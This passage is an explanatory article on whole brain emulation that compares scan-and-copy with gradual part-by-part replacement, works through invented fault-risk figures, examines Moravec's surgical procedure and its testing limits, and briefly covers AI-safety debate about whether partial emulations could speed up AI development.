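# Whole brain emulation in stages: replacing a brain part by part and checking each step

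## What whole brain emulation is and how a brain might be transferred

Whole brain emulation means building a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain, at a chosen level of detail, and so behaves as that brain would. Popular writing usually calls it "uploading". Nobody has emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal, so the subject still consists largely of proposals.

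Later work refers back to a plan that came out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the plan as scanning one brain in fine detail and then running a software model built from the scan. In other proposals, which work in stages, engineers would model one part of a living brain, compare the model with the tissue, connect it in the tissue's place and test the result before starting on the next part.

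### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the nerve cells that carry its signals. A neuron receives signals from other neurons through branching fibres called dendrites. When the combined input is strong enough, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. The spike travels along another fibre, the axon, to other cells.

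A synapse is the junction where one neuron signals to another. At most synapses, a spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres and makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. The human brain has more than 100 trillion synapses.

Synapses also change, a property called plasticity. Repeated stimulation can strengthen a synapse, and over longer periods neurons grow new connections and lose old ones. Learning and memory depend on these changes, so a model with fixed connections might match a brain for a moment but could not keep learning as the brain does.

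A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Researchers published the first one in 1986, for *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons, and have since completed maps of the adult fruit fly's brain, which has roughly 140,000. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) points out that a connectome records one brain at one moment, and that the number of synapses between two neurons does not directly indicate how strongly one affects the other. The map also omits neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that alters how neurons respond. The usual example of these limits is the worm, whose wiring has been public for four decades but whose brain activity scientists still cannot reproduce in a computer. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT who works on the problem, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded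 to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information to simulate a brain.

### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means making one machine reproduce how another works. In their usage, a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also matches the internal causes of those results.

They give a stricter version in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, I its input and O its output. Then

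x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)),

where f is the rule that carries each state into the next and g is the rule that turns a state into output. Now take a second system with its own state X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Two models could therefore pass the same output test when only one of them is an emulation.

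Taken literally, the strict definition would rule out emulating a brain. Even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences between the model and the original grow until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, which requires the model's errors to stay smaller than the brain's own noise. The model then behaves as the original might well have, though perhaps not as it actually did.

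Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, adopt the same distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model could learn the author's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably generate a plausible but made-up answer, because the diary contains too little information to determine the state of the author's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the same internal trace that the author's brain holds, or report that there was none.

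Recording more may not make the approach work. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that everything a person could record of their experiences and actions in a lifetime would come to less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, while the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths. That is at most about two bits per synapse, and some of those bits would be needed to specify which neurons the synapse connects.

The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project that will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The main instrument, functional MRI, tracks blood oxygen. Schons writes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that, at a typical resolution of one cubic millimetre, each measurement averages tens of thousands of neurons over one to three seconds. A model fitted to such data may predict the next scan well and help medicine,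 but by the definition above it is a simulation.

Success then depends on the "chosen level of detail". Emulating an old computer does not require modelling the electrons in its chips, because the logic runs the same way regardless of what individual electrons do. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and they assume that brains have it too, at some level between atoms and whole regions. They accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants placed the level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track each cell's membrane currents and internal chemistry. A couple thought early emulations might need to model the states of protein complexes. The question is still open. Jeffrey Brown, another MIT doctoral student whom the McGovern Institute interviewed, sees no scientific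 consensus on what "good enough" means.

Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for a model to count as an emulation, including a complete and verified connectome, and treat its accuracy as a separate quantity to measure. This accuracy is usually called fidelity, meaning how closely a model matches the original on stated measures.

### Three routes from brain to computer

Most researchers have a scan-and-copy approach in mind. They would record what they could of the brain's activity during life. After death they would fix the tissue chemically, remove it, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image every section. Software would trace each neuron from one section to the next, people would correct the tracing errors, and modellers would turn the result into a running program. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes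 (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes).

In scan-and-copy, the original brain is gone before the emulation first runs. If the emulation behaves wrongly, its builders can go back to the scan and try again, but they can't take any more measurements from the brain. Scan-and-copy is therefore a single-shot transfer, meaning that the whole brain is given up before anyone has tested any part of the emulation as a replacement.

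Non-destructive scanning would leave the original unharmed and create the emulation as a second individual. The scanner would have to resolve structures as thin as 50 nanometres through some 15 centimetres of living tissue that moves with every heartbeat, without heating, poisoning or otherwise disturbing it. Sandberg and Bostrom judged that only MRI came close even in principle, and that it would probably fail for two reasons. Each doubling of resolution cuts the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of eight, and the natural drift of water molecules blurs anything finer than about 7.7 micrometres, roughly 150 times the width of the thinnest axons. With special receivers, MRI had reached a resolution of just under 4 micrometres in a 30-hour imaging run.

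As an alternative, they considered placing a trillion microscopic machines at the neurons to send data through a network of fibres. The fibres alone would take up about 41% as much space as the blood in the brain. They concluded that the prospects did not look good. Zanichelli and colleagues still describe synapse-level mapping as inherently destructive.

Gradual replacement swaps pieces of a living brain for artificial components, one at a time, until no tissue is left. Each component has to exchange signals with the remaining brain just as the original piece did. Once the whole system is artificial, its owner could move the information in it to other hardware. This method also destroys the original tissue, but bit by bit, while the person stays alive and active. The physicist J. D. Bernal imagined something like this in 1929, and the roboticist Hans Moravec popularised a neuron-by-neuron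 version in the late 1980s. Whether the person at the end is the same person who began is as much a philosophical question as an engineering one.

Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that gradual replacement would come first. The equipment would have to scan a living, changing brain and also connect to it seamlessly at a scale below a thousandth of a millimetre, and anyone who could build that could certainly scan a dead brain by taking it apart. This argument seems sound, but it concerns which method will be available first, not which one a patient should prefer. They allow that gradual replacement might eventually become the preferred method if non-destructive scanning proves impossible.

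### The 2008 success levels

What would count as having succeeded? Sandberg and Bostrom answer with a ladder of nine criteria.

| Level | Name | What meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's objects at one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, with an entry for each object |
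| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with a substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species-generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to the original brain's than any other brain's is, with most memories and skills intact |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular social role, such as a job |
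| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person |

The first three rungs are preparation, and Sandberg and Bostrom do not count them as emulations. They include 6a to 6c for their philosophical interest, but regard them as poorly understood and hard to test, so they confine most of their analysis to levels 1 to 5. They also leave open how 6a, 6b and 6c relate to one another, and whether an emulation that reached levels 4 and 5 would also reach any of the three. In principle, an emulation could pass every behavioural test on the ladder and it could still be unclear whether it had reached 6b or 6c.

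Level 5 is looser than it first appears. Its main criterion is comparative, so a mediocre likeness could pass if every other brain resembled the original even less. The requirement to keep most memories and skills is stricter, but "most" has no numerical threshold.

Sandberg and Bostrom leave partial brain emulations, which emulate one region or subsystem, outside the hierarchy, though they call them important milestones. This is an awkward gap for staged transfer, because the criteria describe whole brains and do not cover a person who has had a single region of their living brain replaced. The nearest equivalent would be to ask whether the mixed system of tissue and component still meets level 5 for that person.

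In mammals, researchers have completed only parts of the earliest stages. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human sample mapped at the same resolution is also about a cubic millimetre, and as of September 2025 researchers had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. A complete mouse map may take another 10 to 15 years, according to an estimate reported by the McGovern Institute. A recent engineering review concluded that tracing every connection in the human brain is far beyond current technology and budgets, according to Universal-Sci's *Scientists can copy parts of your brain* (2026).

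Headlines about "human-scale" models can mislead, because a model can have as many neurons as a human brain without emulating anyone's brain. Jianfeng Feng's group at Fudan University ran one such model, with 86 billion neurons, on 14,012 graphics processors, about 120 times slower than real time. An MRI scan of Feng's brain guided the model's wiring, but MRI cannot show individual synapses, so the connections between neurons are largely guesses. Schons reports moderate correlations between the model's predicted brain scans and Feng's real ones, and treats the model as a proof of concept.

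### Two meanings of "in stages"

Writers on emulation use the language of stages for two quite different programmes.

One way a brain might be transferred is by replacing it gradually and checking every step. Each component takes over from a piece of a person's brain, and the result is compared with the person's own tissue and behaviour before the swap. If a component fails, the rest of the brain is still there.

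The other programme does the research in stages and leaves living brains intact. Researchers build models from scans and recordings, starting with small animals or single regions, and check them before attempting anything larger. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend this approach. They want complete data on wiring, activity and molecules, all collected from the same individual worm, fish larva or fly, so that modellers can find out which biological details an emulation needs before anyone funds work on a mammal. Models of the fly and the worm already reproduce some behaviours.

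Success in one programme only partly carries over to the other. A regional model that predicts recordings accurately has not been tested exchanging signals with living neurons in real time. A component that works in one patient's brain does not show that a scan of dead tissue holds enough information to rebuild the rest. For a person who chose scan-and-copy, the transfer would still be single-shot, however many partial models of other brains had passed their tests.

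## Reasons for and against transferring a brain in stages

A staged transfer would let the builders find faults while most of the original brain is still alive, which would help them explain those faults. But it would mean operating on a living person many times, and it may need technology much harder to build than a scanner.

### What can go wrong in a single-shot transfer

Suppose a woman's emulation starts up and cannot recognise faces. Before the transfer, her doctors could have shown her photographs, recorded activity in the relevant brain region and compared the recordings with the model. Now they have only the measurements they took then, without knowing that faces would be a problem.

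The scan may also have missed something. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies how neuroscience bears on AI safety, lists things that a wiring map leaves out, including glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), chemical flows outside the synapses, the receptors for small signalling proteins called neuropeptides, and any information that neurons store by switching genes on and off. Byrnes doubts that animals store most of their memories in this last way, but thinks a much weaker version of the idea is possible. If the scan did not record something that matters, no later computation can recover it. The builders could fill the gap with average values from other brains, which might produce a healthy mind but not necessarily hers.

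Finding the cause of a fault would also be hard. Brain regions feed signals back to one another, so an error in one soon distorts activity in many. If 1,000 artificial parts all start at once, the fault could be in any of them, or in the interaction between any of 499,500 pairs. It could also be in the simulated or robotic body that an emulation needs, or in the environment it senses. With gradual replacement, researchers can check the newest component first, although an earlier component may have a fault that takes months to appear.

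Finally, a single-shot transfer tests all the parts together for the first time during the transfer itself. Software engineers call this big-bang integration and generally try to avoid it, because parts that work alone can fail in combination. A component that responds slightly late may do no harm among living neurons but upset a feedback loop when its neighbours are also late. A staged transfer would also end with all the parts artificial, but it would replace them one at a time, with a chance to stop between replacements.

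Sandberg and Bostrom quote the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who wanted designers of untested technologies to list their unproven assumptions and propose experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. He called this "falsifiable design". Gradual replacement fits this standard well, since every step is an experiment with a predicted result. But animal research can also meet it, without experimenting on a patient.

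### Refitting a stored scan

Defenders of scan-and-copy can answer some of these objections well, because only the data collection is limited to one attempt. The builders can refit the model to the stored scan and rerun it. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg points out that people could stop an emulation, delete it or restore it from a backup. That would make faults much easier to find, since the builders could change one setting, watch the result, restore the exact starting state and change another. No surgeon can do that with a living brain, because it never returns to exactly the same state.

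So refitting largely solves the problems of locating faults and of testing everything together. A bad first run matters less if a second can follow the next day. Refitting doesn't help with information that the scan missed.

To refit the woman's emulation, the builders also have to know how she would have responded. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that brain interfaces and detailed recordings of daily life, though not enough to build an emulation from, could provide a standard of normal function. Without one, the builders might keep adjusting the model until it seemed healthy and pleasant, even if it was still inaccurate.

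### A worked example with invented numbers

A toy calculation shows how these considerations trade off. All its numbers are invented. Divide a brain into n = 1,000 parts, and give each artificial part a chance p = 0.1% of a serious fault, independently of the others. With no later repairs, a single-shot transfer produces 1,000 sound parts with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Even with very reliable parts, then, the whole is more likely than not to contain a serious fault.

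If the builders check each part as they connect it, and the checks catch and repair a fraction c = 95% of the faults, the risk that a part remains faulty falls to 0.005%. The chance that all the parts are sound rises to 0.99995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

But each step also involves surgery. If every operation has a 0.05% chance of seriously harming the patient, the chance of getting through 1,000 of them without serious harm is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. The chance that the result is sound and the patient avoids serious harm is therefore about 0.95 × 0.61, or 0.58.

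Staging stops paying when the surgery adds as much risk as the checks remove:

(1 − h)(1 − (1 − c)p) = 1 − p, which for small risks gives h ≈ cp.

Here that is 0.095% per step. The condition doesn't depend on the number of parts, so using fewer, larger parts helps only if it changes the risks themselves. Brain operations today carry a risk considerably higher than one in a thousand, so on these numbers a staged transfer by repeated conventional surgery would do worse than transferring the whole brain at once. At one operation a week, 1,000 steps would also take about 19 years.

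The comparison so far is unfair to scan-and-copy because it ignores the faults that refitting could repair. If the builders could later use the stored scan to repair half of the faults, scan-and-copy's chance of success would rise from 0.37 to 0.61, slightly better than the staged route's 0.58. The two routes would be equally likely to succeed if refitting repaired about 45% of the faults, but nobody knows what share it would repair.

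The sum also gives every failure the same weight, although some are worse than others. A patient harmed at step 100 can refuse step 101 and keep the other nine-tenths of their brain. But gradual replacement puts a living person's remaining years at risk, while someone who chooses scan-and-copy after death has little to lose. Two people who accept all the numbers above could therefore reasonably choose differently.

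Multiplying 1,000 separate chances makes sense only if faults in different parts are independent. The builders would probably use one theory of how neurons work for every component, so a mistake in the theory would affect them all. If every model leaves out a chemical process that acts over weeks, and there is a 20% chance that this omission is serious, the single-shot figure falls to 0.8 × 0.37, or about 0.29.

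Whether staging helps with such a fault depends on how long the tests last. If each test lasts a day, all 1,000 components pass and the patient ends up with 1,000 defective parts. More tests of the same kind cannot raise the chance of success above 0.8. If the first test runs long enough, the builders discover the fault while 999 pieces of living tissue are still in place. The table compares the two cases, assuming that the scan did not record the missing process and so refitting cannot repair the shared fault.

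| Route | Independent faults only | With a 20% risk of a shared fault that every test misses | With a 20% risk of a shared fault that the first test reveals and the builders repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot, no later repair | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Single-shot, half of the independent faults repaired from the scan | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Staged, harmless surgery | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Staged, 0.05% risk of harm per step | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

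If there is a shared fault that the first test can reveal, staging overtakes refitting, by 0.58 to 0.49. This suggests that staging may help mainly by exposing one big mistake early, more than by catching many small ones. Animal experiments could expose some of the same mistakes and would benefit both routes. The calculation also leaves out errors that are too small for any single check to detect but may add up over many steps.

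### The roadmap's case against gradual replacement

Sandberg and Bostrom expected scanning of dead brains to come before gradual replacement, because gradual replacement requires all the same technology and a good deal more.

One difficulty is that living brains move. Sandberg and Bostrom cite measurements in cats, where each pulse of arterial blood shifts the tissue by 110 to 266 micrometres for about a third of a second, and breathing shifts it by 300 to 950 micrometres. The tissue may stay still for as little as 5 to 20 milliseconds. The researchers who took these measurements suggested using a heart bypass to keep the blood flowing steadily. That might work for one scanning session, but hardly for years of replacements. The movement is a bigger problem for an external scanner than for the connections, since an implant that floats with the tissue would move much less relative to it.

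Movement is one difficulty. Sandberg and Bostrom also thought it unclear whether neural activity alone would reveal the brain's connections and memories, even with a microscopic probe at every neuron.

Their verdict on which method will come first assumes that engineers build each component from a synapse-level scan. Engineers could instead record the signals that enter and leave a region and fit a model to them. A replacement part made this cruder way might arrive well before either full technology. By the strict definition, however, it would be a simulation rather than an emulation, and it might fail in situations that the recordings never covered. The verdict looks right for gradual replacement by true emulations, but cruder parts for a few regions might come first.

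### Could partial emulations make AI more dangerous?

Some AI safety researchers object to emulation research whether or not it leads to a staged transfer. Byrnes describes an early form of the worry, in which scientists trying to emulate a brain would probably come to understand its learning algorithms before they could emulate anybody. Someone would then use those algorithms to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

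By 2026 critics had developed this into a case against the whole field. Some aspects of the brain are much easier to copy than others. Fast electrical signalling is comparatively well understood, while the slow molecular changes behind long-term learning are not. Useful pieces will therefore exist long before a complete emulation does. An AI developer can take a piece, enlarge it, retrain it and combine it with existing systems, without caring whether the result resembles any particular person. The hoped-for benefit, a digital person with human values who could help to keep AI under control, comes only at the end, if at all. These critics use "partial emulation" so broadly that even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count.

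They are also skeptical of two ways around the problem. Emulation researchers might use machine learning to fill gaps in their data, but training tends to make a model more capable faster than it makes it more human. The researchers might also work in secret, but a project this large would have to avoid leaks for many years.

The objection seems to apply especially to gradual replacement. A component that takes over from living tissue has to run in real time and keep learning, and its makers would need to prove that it works before anyone implanted it. Such a component is close to what an AI developer might want to copy. A scan-and-copy project could in theory hold back its running models until late, although in practice it too would have to test small pieces along the way.

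Investors are funding AI based on the brain. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company that wants to build brain-inspired models that use far less power than large language models. The investment suggests that AI developers would soon notice useful findings about the brain, but it doesn't show whether emulation research will produce findings that help them.

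Byrnes thinks that wiring maps, at least, would do more good than harm. In his view, the cortex runs a large learning algorithm and its connections mostly record what that algorithm has learned, so mapping them gives only indirect information about how it learns. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain hundreds of specialised circuits, and a map would help greatly in working out what they do. He believes some of these circuits produce human social instincts, so understanding them might help people build AI that cares about others. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne similarly argue that existing brain maps omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour, and that these structures could offer clues about what to reward an AI for.

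Both arguments are for mapping the brain, so they offer only limited support for staged transfer. A map of the cortex may reveal little about how it learns, but a working replacement for a piece of cortex has to reproduce that learning. Byrnes himself hopes scientists will work out the cortex's algorithm later rather than sooner.

### Will emulation arrive in time to matter?

Another response is that emulation will come too late to affect the development of AI either way. Schons has guessed that a first human emulation might be possible by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars, if models of much smaller brains succeed first. He added that it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer.

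Sceptics in the 2026 debate expect general AI well before then. They also doubt that AI could make emulation possible immediately, because much of the work is physical. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can study how they change. A trial on a mouse brain would take another two to four months, and so would preparing and scanning a human one. The sceptics estimate that the whole effort would take about six months if nearly everything went right, and more realistically over a year. By then, they argue, AI systems would do most intellectual work better and far more cheaply than an emulated person.

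Supporters of emulation reply that governments might agree to halt AI development, which would give emulation time to catch up. They add that AI companies are making rapid progress without relying on brain research, so partial emulations would add little to the danger. The critics answer that emulation research would become a way to continue AI research during a halt.

Late arrival weakens the hope that emulated people could help manage AI. It does less to reduce the worry that emulation research could speed up AI development, because partial emulations could be useful to AI developers decades before anyone completes a whole brain. How serious this is depends on whether AI developers can still learn from the brain by then, which the two sides disagree about. Staged transfer is the form of emulation least likely to arrive in time, because replacing even one brain would take so long. The reasons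 for wanting it are mostly medical and personal, and they do not depend on whether it arrives before advanced AI.

### The moral status of partial emulations

Emulations might be able to suffer. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) treats the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes a "principle of analogy" for deciding how to treat them. According to the bioethics news site BioEdge, this means researchers should give a software brain the same respect as the laboratory animal it copies. The principle is harder to apply to a single region, which has no obvious living counterpart with interests of its own. A model of the circuits involved in pain would presumably call for more caution than a model of the retina.

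The same concern complicates refitting a stored scan. In *From Structure to Self*, Koene (2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations during model selection among the ethical problems of developing whole brain emulation. If a faulty human emulation is conscious, each failed run might create a confused or suffering person, whom the builders would then have to switch off or look after. Sandberg argues that if it is wrong to end the life of a biological person in the same condition, it is also wrong to switch off the emulation. He foresees "a large number of emulation 'patients' requiring significant resources". Backups reduce the problem a little, since an emulation restored from a backup loses only the memories formed after it was saved.

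In a staged transfer, the person at risk from a faulty component is usually the patient, who has agreed to the operation and may be able to report that something is wrong. These safeguards do not cover components that researchers first run on their own in a laboratory, or the animals they would use to develop them.

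## Replacing a brain part by part: the procedure and the choice of part

Most discussions of gradual replacement go back to an operation that Hans Moravec described in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He had published a shorter version in *Dualism through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986), where he told readers they could take it as a thought experiment, though he considered it a real possibility. Nobody has attempted the operation, and most of the equipment for it does not exist.

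The operation includes the two tests that any staged transfer would depend on. In a shadow test, the surgeon gives the component the same inputs as the tissue and compares their outputs, while the brain uses only the tissue's. In a substitution test, the surgeon temporarily sends the rest of the brain the component's outputs instead of the tissue's, and can undo the change.

### Moravec's operation

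In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) imagines a robot surgeon operating on a patient who is awake. The surgeon opens the skull and places a hand packed with microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the first few millimetres in three dimensions and detect the neurons firing. The surgeon uses these measurements and a thorough general knowledge of how human brains are organised to write a program that models the top layer.

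Next, in the shadow test, the hand sends the program copies of the signals that reach the real layer, and a screen highlights any difference between the program's output and the layer's. The surgeon adjusts the program until the two match almost perfectly.

Next the patient gets a button. While they hold it down, electrodes override the nearby neurons and inject the program's output wherever the layer would have sent signals. The patient switches back and forth and should feel no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent. The layer still responds to signals, but its output no longer has any effect, so the surgeon cuts the cells loose and sucks them away. The hand then sinks a fraction of a millimetre and starts on the next layer.

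Moravec sets no pass mark beyond a near-perfect match and no felt difference. The failure conditions below are what each step seems to require.

| Step | What goes in | What the surgeon compares | What would count as failure | Can the surgeon undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a layer | Chemical maps and recordings of firing | Repeated measurements with one another | Missing cells or connections, or a change in the tissue | Yes, if measuring does no harm |
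| Write a model | The measurements and general knowledge of neurons | The model's output with the recorded output | No settings reproduce the recordings | Yes |
| Shadow test and tuning | Live copies of the layer's inputs | The component's output with the layer's | Differences larger than the layer's normal variation | Yes, the component drives nothing |
| Button | The same inputs, with the component now driving the brain | The patient with the button pressed and released | Any difference that the patient or surgeon notices | Mostly, but the rest of the brain keeps whatever effects the test had |
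| Permanent connection | The same | Nothing, in Moravec's account | The component and the idle layer drift apart | Yes, while the layer is healthy |
| Removal | Nothing new | The patient before and after | A problem that was absent while the idle layer was in place | No |
| Next layer | Signals from living tissue and earlier components | As before, for the new layer | As before, or a fault in an earlier component | Only for the new layer |

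A shadow test can use recorded inputs and run at any speed, but in a substitution test the computer must run in real time to keep pace with the living neurons. The Fudan model of 86 billion neurons ran about 120 times slower than real time, so it could in principle undergo a shadow test but not a substitution test.

Moravec also has the surgeon remove the idle layer immediately, which wastes a chance to keep testing its replacement. While the tissue is still alive and receiving its inputs, the surgeon could run the shadow test in reverse, using the tissue to check the component that has taken over from it. If the patient went home for a month with both in place, the surgeon would learn far more than from a few presses of a button, and could still switch back to the original.

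Some retellings leave out the button. In *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* (Strout, 1994), the surgeon removes the cells before connecting the simulation, so each layer becomes a small single-shot transfer. Strout liked the idea but thought its complications "boggle the mind".

Moravec's own version has a similar weakness at the end. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand, the body dies and the computer is connected to a robot body. Every component has passed its tests with signals from the old body, but this step changes all of those signals at once and can't be reversed.

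### What a button test can miss

Moravec's own 1986 essay gives a good reason not to rely on what the patient notices. It describes people whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, to treat epilepsy. They seemed almost unaffected, and only careful experiments showed that, for example, when they saw the word "brush", they could not pick out a brush with their left hand. If someone can lose the largest bundle of fibres in the brain without obvious effects, feeling no difference after a small replacement is weak evidence that the replacement works.

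The surgeon would also benefit from a second button that silences the piece of tissue without replacing it. If the patient can't feel that either, the surgeon has learned very little from the first button.

Time is another problem. Suppose the brain uses a certain pathway at random, on average once every T days. The chance that it comes into use during a test lasting t days is

1 − e^(−t/T).

If the brain uses a pathway once a day, a ten-minute test has a 0.7% chance of catching it in use. To reach 95%, the test has to last about three times the average interval between uses, which is three days for this pathway and three years for one used annually. The surgeon can shorten the test by showing the patient faces or asking about their childhood, but only for functions that somebody thinks to test.

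The button also leaves the tissue's chemistry in place, because Moravec's electrodes replace only the layer's electrical output. Neurons and glial cells release slow-acting substances that spread to their neighbours, and they clear other substances away. The living layer keeps doing this while the patient presses the button, so the brain first goes without it when the surgeon removes the layer, which is irreversible.

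The component could also pass its test and later lose its long-distance connections, even while running exactly the same program. The surgeon's hand can't reach targets on the far side of the brain, so it would have to signal to them through the axons that lead there from the layer. But an axon that has lost its cell body degenerates, typically within days or weeks. To avoid this, the hardware would have to reach the receiving cells directly or somehow keep the severed axons alive.

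Faults in learning take longer to show. A component might match the tissue perfectly at first but change its synapses by a slightly wrong rule. If the error strengthened a synapse by an extra 1% each day, the synapse would reach twice its proper strength in 70 days.

Finally, when the patient releases the button, the rest of the brain goes from responding to the component to responding to the tissue, which may be in a different state. In the 1988 version, the tissue keeps receiving its inputs, so its state should stay close to the component's. In the 1986 version, relays disconnect the tissue, so it could resume from whatever state it had drifted into.

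Small differences can also grow on their own in a chaotic circuit. A difference that doubled every 50 milliseconds would be about a thousand times larger after half a second. This may not matter much, since Sandberg and Bostrom point out that brains work despite considerable noise. But the switch itself might cause a flicker on release even if the component works properly, and a smooth release does not show that the component and the part it replaces contain the same memories.

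A longer test makes this worse. If the component runs for a week, it stores a week of learning. The tissue has either missed that week or spent it receiving signals that its own output could not influence. Updating the component only requires reading the tissue, but updating the tissue would require rewriting synapses in living cells one by one, which nobody knows how to do.

The longer a substitution test runs, the more faults it can reveal and the harder it becomes to undo. Moravec's brief button press is easy to undo but tests very little. The most practical compromise may be to switch control between the component and the tissue every few hours, so that neither falls far behind the other.

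### How small should the pieces be?

Moravec's method replaces pieces larger than a single neuron, although writers often describe it as neuron-by-neuron replacement. The 1986 version replaces clumps of about 100 neurons, and the 1988 version replaces layers. A human brain contains about 860 million clumps of that size, so replacing one per second without a break would take 27 years.

Small pieces are easier to model, but they have more surface for their size, and every connection that crosses the surface needs an artificial substitute. A cube with 1 cm sides has a surface of 6 square centimetres. Cutting it into 1 mm cubes produces 1,000 cubes, each with a surface of 6 square millimetres, or 60 square centimetres in all. A volume V cut into cubes of side s has a total surface of 6V/s, so halving the side doubles the total surface.

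That total counts every internal face twice, once for each of the cubes that share it. Engineers would need a physical interface at an internal face only when the first of its two cubes is replaced, because once both are artificial they can exchange signals in software. The small cubes therefore need 33 square centimetres of interface, 27 inside and 6 outside, compared with 6 for replacing the whole cube at once.

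The order of replacement also affects how many interfaces must work at once. Replacing scattered cubes would require many small interfaces, while Moravec's layers need only one main interface, which moves down through the brain with the surgeon's hand.

To get a rough idea of how many connections cross a surface, take mouse cortex, which packs about 4 kilometres of axon into each cubic millimetre. If the axons run equally in all directions, the number that cross a square millimetre is half the length in a cubic millimetre, or about 2 million. A 1 mm cube would then have 12 million crossings for roughly 120,000 neurons, about 100 for every cell. A 1 cm cube of the same tissue would have about ten per cell. (Human cortex is less dense, and only 2 to 4 mm thick, so a real 1 cm cube would be partly white matter, the long-distance wiring underneath.)

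### Why long axons complicate the geometry

The surface calculation works best for connections between neighbours. Some axons only pass through a cube on their way between two other places. Removing the cube cuts these axons, so the replacement component has to relay signals unrelated to its own function.

Other axons start in the cube and end many centimetres away. A short connection can move into software as soon as the next cube is replaced, but a long one needs a physical link until the tissue at its far end is replaced too, perhaps hundreds of steps later. Suppose surgeons replace pieces in random order and have replaced a fraction q of the brain. The share of long connections with one living end and one artificial end is then 2q(1 − q). This share peaks halfway through the transfer, when half of the brain's long connections need a working link between tissue and machine.

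Replacing matching areas of the two hemispheres in pairs could reduce the number of artificial links needed at any one time. Most fibres in the corpus callosum join matching areas, and most of these fibres would then need a link only briefly. If surgeons instead finished the left hemisphere before starting on the right, all these fibres would need links at the halfway point.

Replacing a single layer of the cortex can mean cutting through neurons. Many large cortical neurons have their cell bodies deep in the cortex and a dendrite that reaches almost to the surface. Removing the top fraction of a millimetre cuts off the ends of these dendrites, so the component has to replace part of a cell. Dendrites carry smoothly varying voltages as well as spikes, which makes their signals harder to reproduce.

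Passing fibres also interfere with stimulation. In *Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation*, the neurologist Mijail Serruya (2017) reviewed what it would take to link a living brain to an emulation. Serruya writes that electrodes stimulate less precisely than they record, partly because current spreads through the tissue and partly because it can activate fibres that are only passing by.

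### Comparing the possible units

The brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, so each neuron has an average of about 1,200 incoming synapses and the same number outgoing. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and Serruya counts nearly 200 areas in each hemisphere, which gives a rough average of over 40 million neurons per area. Many of these neurons send an axon outside their area.

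A component must respond as fast as the tissue it replaces, and the fastest route through that tissue sets the limit. Larger parts tend to allow more time, because spikes in the thinnest axons travel at only about a metre per second, or 10 milliseconds per centimetre, while a computer can send a signal that far almost instantly. But if one important route through a hemisphere crosses only a single synapse, the component has just a few milliseconds to respond on that route.

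| Unit | Connections to re-create | Delay allowed | Ease of testing | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | About 1,200 in and 1,200 out, on average | About a millisecond | Easy to compare outputs, but the patient will notice nothing | Negligible for one, severe if all share the fault |
| Thin layer, 1 square centimetre | Perhaps 200 million on its lower face | About a millisecond | Hard, since a layer cuts through cells and has no function of its own | Slight damage to many functions |
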